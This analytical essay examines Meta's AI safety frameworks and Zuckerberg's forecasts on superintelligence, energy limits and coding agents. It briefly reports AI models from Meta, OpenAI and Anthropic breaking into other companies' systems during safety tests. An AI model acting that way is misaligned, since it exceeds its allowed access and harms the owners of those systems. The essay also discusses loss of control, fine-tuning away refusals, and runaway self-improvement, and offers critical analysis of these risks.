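In May 2024, a month after the interview came out, Meta signed an international set of safety commitments for advanced AI. It published the resulting Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 (Meta, 2025). The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and sorted models into three levels of risk. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced it in April 2026 and added loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI.

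| Risk level | Measure in February 2025 | Measure in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | Release | Deploy |

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as "more rigorous", which is hard to see from these labels. But the labels make the change look bigger than it was, because the 2025 framework also allowed Meta to release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate.

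Meta's 2026 framework is stricter than the 2025 version about what counts as dangerous. Under the 2025 version, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, meaning the attack would not happen without that particular model. Meta could have argued that its model was not unique because a rival had released a similar one. The test is now mostly whether a model would "substantially contribute", and a danger counts as new if people could not have caused it without general-purpose AI. This makes it harder for Meta to excuse a release by pointing to other companies' models.

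The framework also addresses Patel's objection about fine-tuning. Meta says that before releasing open weights, it will consider adversaries who can train the model further, and will itself train the model in dangerous subjects to see how capable it could become. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, given ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and tests it on harder challenges.

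The example standard for biology is that a model should give safe answers to at least 80% of dangerous questions, and to at least 40% when users try known tricks to get around its safeguards. Meta says it may demand more in riskier cases. But these figures measure refusals, and the framework gives no corresponding figure for the case Patel was asking about, a model that somebody has retrained to stop refusing.

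Under the April framework, Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk approves each release. Zuckerberg announced in August that Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them. He wrote that no one, including him, should be the sole decision-maker on superintelligence. The change is a real improvement on a policy that existed mainly in his interviews, but he controls the company, so directors who seriously disagreed with him would be in a weak position.

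### The balance of power

Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay extended his reply to Patel into a general theory of AI safety. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He made the same argument about cybersecurity and business, and concluded that safety comes from people with competing interests checking one another.

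The lawyer example works partly because a court has a judge, and both sides have to appear and follow the rules. In the biological case, nothing comparable stops someone who attacks first.

The theory also does not by itself require open weights. Meta could keep the weights and give everyone a powerful agent through a free service, and Zuckerberg plans to offer free versions to billions of people. Such a service would spread the benefits widely but leave Meta in control of the model. Publishing the weights would spread control too, but Meta's open models would have to stay close to the best closed ones to provide much of a balance.

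Zuckerberg applied the same reasoning to alignment. He argued that developers could not build one superintelligence benevolent to everybody, because people want incompatible things. Meta would instead align each agent with its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. He said people would not trust an agent that worked against them, so if billions of people were using and scrutinising these agents, developers would have solved alignment to individuals' interests.

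Zuckerberg is right that people disagree about values and that a company should be wary of imposing its own. But people trust many products whose faults they cannot see, so popularity would be weak evidence that an agent was safe. An agent that faithfully served a criminal would also be aligned in his sense, apart from any limits Meta had built in. With open weights, the criminal could try to remove those limits. Zuckerberg also conceded that an AI able to improve itself might gain more power than everyone else combined.

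Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right that open-source AI is important, including for defence against hacking. But Lane thought that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the AI was fully open. Lane wanted as much competition as possible.

The newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg was redefining AI safety as a question of who has power, when people might lose control of the systems altogether. Four days before his essay appeared, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test, ABC News reported. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable, and called on governments to pause advanced AI development.

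Platformer's criticism is slightly too strong, since the essay does discuss how people might keep control. Zuckerberg's main answer is that many agents, and models with different values from several laboratories, would check one another. But OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar break-ins by their own models in the preceding weeks. If models from competing companies go wrong in the same way, having more of them protects people much less than he suggests.

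## How soon did he expect superintelligence, and what did he think would slow it?

In April 2024, Zuckerberg thought the supply of electricity would hold back AI progress. In Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg — Llama 3, $10B models, Caesar Augustus, & 1 GW datacenters*, he said (from 25:24) that nobody in the industry could be sure how long the rapid progress would continue. He thought continued progress was likely enough to justify spending tens of billions of dollars, or more than $100 billion, on infrastructure.

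### Energy before money

For several years even rich companies had struggled to buy enough GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Zuckerberg said this shortage was easing, so companies were thinking about much larger investments. He expected them to run short of energy before more building stopped being worth the money. Governments regulate power plants heavily, and transmission lines have to cross other people's land, so adding a large supply of power takes many years. He said Meta would probably build bigger clusters of chips if it could get the power.

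He said many data centres at the time drew 50 or 100 megawatts, and a big one might draw 150. He believed nobody had yet built one that drew a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear plant. He expected somebody would, but said "it's not going to be next year".

These limits were his main reason for doubting that AI would suddenly run out of control. A bigger model needs more chips, the chips need power, and the power takes years to arrive. Even an AI that knew how to build a much smarter successor would have to wait for the chips and power to train it. Zuckerberg thought these constraints made it unlikely that AI would go from somewhat intelligent to extremely intelligent overnight, as some people feared, and that people would "have time to acclimate a bit". He compared AI to the arrival of computers and expected the change to take a couple of decades.

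Patel suggested a slower loop, in which a model writes training data, learns from the best of it, and then writes better data. Zuckerberg agreed that this could work within the limits of a model's design. But he didn't think a model with 8 billion weights would catch up with one that had hundreds of billions and drew on newer research. He concluded (52:31) that the runaway case was not "a particularly likely one".

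The argument is weaker if the same amount of electricity can produce more intelligence each year, and Zuckerberg had just given Patel an example of that. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2 model, which had 70 billion and had come out nine months earlier. Running the newer model takes roughly a ninth of the computing. Some of this gain came from training the small model for longer, which took more computing, but Meta didn't have to wait for a new power station to do it.

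His forecast about gigawatt sites has held up well. Meta had no gigawatt site in 2025, but in October 2026 *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) described the first phase of a gigawatt-scale cluster as part of the infrastructure behind the Muse models, though a first phase may draw less than the full gigawatt. He was also right that construction is slow. Meta's planned one-gigawatt site in Alberta will take two to three years to build and cost about $9 billion, according to *Meta announces its first data center in Canada* (Collins, 2026).

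The sites have still grown quickly. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* that Meta now plans a five-gigawatt data centre in Louisiana and has raised the project's budget from $10 billion to $50 billion. The planned capacity is more than thirty times that of what Zuckerberg called a big data centre in 2024.

### Two forecasts about coding agents

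Meta gave coding a low priority when it built Llama 2, because few people ask coding questions in WhatsApp. Meta then found that training models on code also improved their reasoning about other subjects. By 2025 Zuckerberg was making forecasts about coding agents, AI systems that write, test and correct software by themselves to meet a given goal.

On The Joe Rogan Experience in January 2025 (2:08:16), he said that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid level engineer". He said it would be expensive to run at first, but that over time AI engineers would write much of the code in Meta's apps and AI.

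He was more specific with Patel that April. Meta was building one agent for coding and another for AI research, both meant to advance Llama, and he guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code "going toward these efforts". He meant an agent that would find problems, run tests and write better code than "the average very good person on the team", not autocomplete. The episode's title, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, is much broader than his prediction, since code for Llama research was a small part of Meta's software.

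The January forecast was too early for Meta. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said a year later that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, and that the heaviest users' output had risen 80% in a year (Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026)). Those gains are large, but if Meta had had an AI that could do a mid-level engineer's job, giving one to each engineer should have come closer to doubling output. Meta's own models also lagged. The first Muse Spark was still weak at coding in April 2026, and Mann reported in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* that Meta was asking thousands of engineers to use its in-house agent, MetaCode, so that its models would improve. The forecast was probably more accurate for the companies Meta was trying to catch.

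The April forecast is harder to score. By the time its window closed at the end of October 2026, Meta had replaced Llama with Muse, and Meta does not appear to have published the share of its research code that AI writes. AllMind's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* lists some internal targets. One machine-learning team was supposed to reach 50% to 80% AI-assisted code in February 2026. In the Creation group, 65% of engineers were supposed to write more than three quarters of their code with AI in the first half of the year. These targets don't show what the teams achieved, and "AI-assisted" could include the autocomplete that Zuckerberg had ruled out.

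The best measured figures come from an internal post by Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, in June 2026. Code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen only 36% (Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*). If people were still writing 100 changes for every 100 a year earlier, AI was writing the other 220 of the new total of 320, or 69%. This estimate is crude and covers infrastructure rather than research, but it makes "most of the code" believable.

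It is more doubtful that the code was better than a very good engineer's. Major technical and security incidents rose 40%, and the time employees spent on them rose 70%. Incidents grew much more slowly than code changes, so these figures don't show that the average change got worse. But Meta got much more code and repair work for a modest increase in what users received.

In July 2026, Zuckerberg told staff that progress on agents over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*. He sounded happier on that month's second-quarter earnings call, where he told investors that coding was the first field in which agents had "really taken off" (Meta, 2026). He also said AI was speeding up the development of new apps, but the company gave no figure for the gain, according to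 Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta*. His comments to staff and investors are compatible if agents were useful for coding but could not yet do whole jobs.

Meta had made plans that depended on AI agents doing whole jobs. Katie Paul's investigation for Reuters, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), describes Project OT, which Zuckerberg and his deputies devised in January 2026. Agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, with layoffs in May and November. Meta laid off 10% of its staff in May, but the night before those layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round. Employees were in revolt by then, and internal data suggested that the agents were not raising productivity as much as hoped. The Next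 Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* attributes the retreat to the technology, though the revolt probably mattered too.

AI probably did begin writing most of the code, or close to it, around when Zuckerberg said it would. He seems to have been wrong about how much else would follow from that, which is odd because he had explained to Patel why writing code faster might not speed up everything else.

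### Why an intelligence explosion need not be fast

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI's abilities that could follow once AI does the work of improving AI. Patel argued to Zuckerberg in April 2025 that a company that automated software engineering and AI research could run millions of copies of its best researcher, and that these copies might repeat all the progress from Llama 1 to Llama 4 in weeks or months. By this argument, the first company to do so would reach superintelligence first.

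Zuckerberg found this "pretty compelling" and said it was why Meta had a big coding effort. But he objected to the idea of a fast takeoff, in which everything happens in weeks or months, because Nvidia needs time to make each new generation of chips reliable. Somebody then has to design the network, put up the building, get the permits and find the energy. In his view, solving one engineering bottleneck always exposes the next.

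Zuckerberg had suggested to Fridman that people were another bottleneck. They have to learn how to use an assistant while its developers learn what they want from it. Even a perfect assistant could not remember a conversation from two years ago if it had not existed then. This is a good reason to expect good products to take time, but an AI doing research on other AIs doesn't need a history of personal conversations.

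His best example came from Meta's advertising team, which had tried some years earlier to automate its experiments on ad ranking. The system would analyze every past experiment, identify what had worked, and propose new ones. But the engineers already had more good ideas than they could test with the computing power and users available.

A small improvement to an advertising system shows up only in a large group of people. Zuckerberg said a test needs hundreds of thousands or millions of them, and that about 3.5 billion people used Meta's products. At a million people per test:

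3,500,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 3,500 separate tests at once

Smaller groups would allow more tests, and one person can sometimes be in two tests that don't affect each other. But if the engineers already have 5,000 good ideas, an AI that supplies another 50,000 of the same quality adds nothing. Zuckerberg said the AI's ideas would have to be better on average than the human ideas already selected to be even marginally useful.

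That condition is right only if nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without testing it. Even if most of the AI's ideas are poor, the team gains immediately if the AI can pick out 200 excellent ones, perhaps by trying them on old data, to replace the 200 weakest tests in the queue. Zuckerberg expected AI to become useful here "pretty quickly", and thought that in five or ten years its ideas might be better than any group of people could produce.

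A lot of AI research doesn't have this bottleneck because it doesn't need users. A program can check whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. An AI that rewrites the software running on a chip can time the result in seconds. Researchers can try a new training method on a small model before using it on a large one, though small experiments can mislead. This work still needs computing power, sometimes a great deal, but it can go as fast as the hardware allows, and some of it lets the same hardware do more.

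### "Now in sight"

Three months after that interview, Zuckerberg sounded more convinced. He opened his letter of 30 July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*, by writing that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement slow but "undeniable" and wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight".

The letter gives no example of self-improvement, so it is hard to judge how significant the claim is. It could mean anything from an agent tidying training code to a model finding a better way to train its successor. In a video released with the letter, Zuckerberg spoke of "AI systems improving themselves", without the word "our" (Fox Business' *Zuckerberg wants to give everyone their own personal superintelligence*). That claim is weaker because it could rest on evidence from other companies' systems. Meta's newest models at the time were still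 the disappointing Llama 4 generation.

Most of the letter is about who should direct superintelligence. Zuckerberg wrote that others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output". Meta would instead give each person a "personal superintelligence" that knew them well and helped with their own goals, whether that meant making something or being a better friend. People would use it mainly through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. He thought the rest of the decade would probably decide which approach prevailed, whereas in 2024 he had talked about a couple of decades.

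The two visions are harder to separate than the letter suggests. People will use a very capable AI in their jobs and businesses, partly to do work they now pay somebody else for. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg was planning Project OT less than six months after he wrote against a force "replacing large swaths of society".

He has consistently expected jobs to change rather than vanish, mostly because of what happened to farming. He told Rogan that most people once had to farm to feed everyone, that only about 2% do now, and that the rest moved into other jobs, creative pursuits and more leisure. He guessed that AI would continue this trend, though he conceded that it was too early to know and that "maybe this time" would be different. In his August 2026 essay for Meta he went further, predicting more employment over time, in many smaller companies. He argued that computing power will always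 be limited, so it will make more sense to use it for valuable inventions than for automating jobs people already do. The farming analogy is reassuring about the long run, but that change took generations, and former farm workers could move into jobs that machines could not do. Superintelligence would leave fewer of those. The argument from limited computing is better, but it doesn't show what the remaining jobs would pay, and it gets weaker as computing gets cheaper.

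### A hundred times more from each gigawatt

The August 2026 essay also includes a passage in tension with his argument from physical limits. Zuckerberg wrote that any lab would fall behind if it refused to give its AI substantial computing power for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself or its successors and the improved system does the same again. He wrote that a self-improving AI focused on efficiency could in theory get "100x or more intelligence out of each gigawatt". It might then have more effective computing power than everyone else combined, while running on only a fraction of the world's machines.

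The fraction can be very small. Take a laboratory with 1% of the world's computing, and count each percentage point as one unit. A hundredfold gain turns its 1 unit into 100. Everyone else still has 99, so the laboratory has 100 out of 199, or just over half. The same calculation gives the other figures here:

| Laboratory's share of the world's computing | Effective share after a tenfold gain | Effective share after a hundredfold gain |
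|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

In October 2026 Zuckerberg told investors he planned to make Muse, Meta's personal agent, ten times as efficient in its use of computing within a year, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese report on the call. The plan covers only one product, and making an agent more efficient is not the same as making it more intelligent. Still, it suggests that he considers a tenfold efficiency gain possible with ordinary engineering.

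The table assumes that nobody else gets the improvement. Zuckerberg wrote in the same essay that competitors copy innovations within months, which would bring the laboratory's share back down. But he also thought a two-month lead was extremely valuable, and a system that kept improving itself might have found the next gain by the time competitors had copied the last one.

In 2024, Zuckerberg argued that AI could not run away because gigawatt-scale data centers take years to build. They still do, but a hundredfold gain in efficiency would let one existing site do the work of a hundred. If the gain came from better software, the laboratory could install it without applying for a permit. There may be no such gain to find, and physical limits would slow the search for one because experiments use computing power. Those limits would offer much less protection against runaway AI after somebody found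 it.

Meta's own building programme weakens the protection further, because if a breakthrough comes, the machines to run it on will already be there. In October 2025 Zuckerberg said Meta was "aggressively front-loading" its computing capacity in case AI reached important milestones early, as PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* reported. This is sensible for a company that doesn't want to run short of capacity.

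Zuckerberg suggested that several laboratories might reach recursive self-improvement at about the same time and keep one another in check. He also proposed that Meta and others build so much computing power that they could give self-improving systems enough to stay competitive and still leave a large majority for people's own goals. He thought laboratories should monitor what these systems were trying to do and coordinate if they saw signs of harm.

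By his own arithmetic, if laboratories gave 90% of the world's computing to people and 10% to self-improving AI, and only the AI had the hundredfold gain, people would direct about 8% of the effective total. They would keep their 90% share only if the AI's discoveries reached everyone else's machines almost as soon as it made them. He does not explain in the essay who would ensure this.
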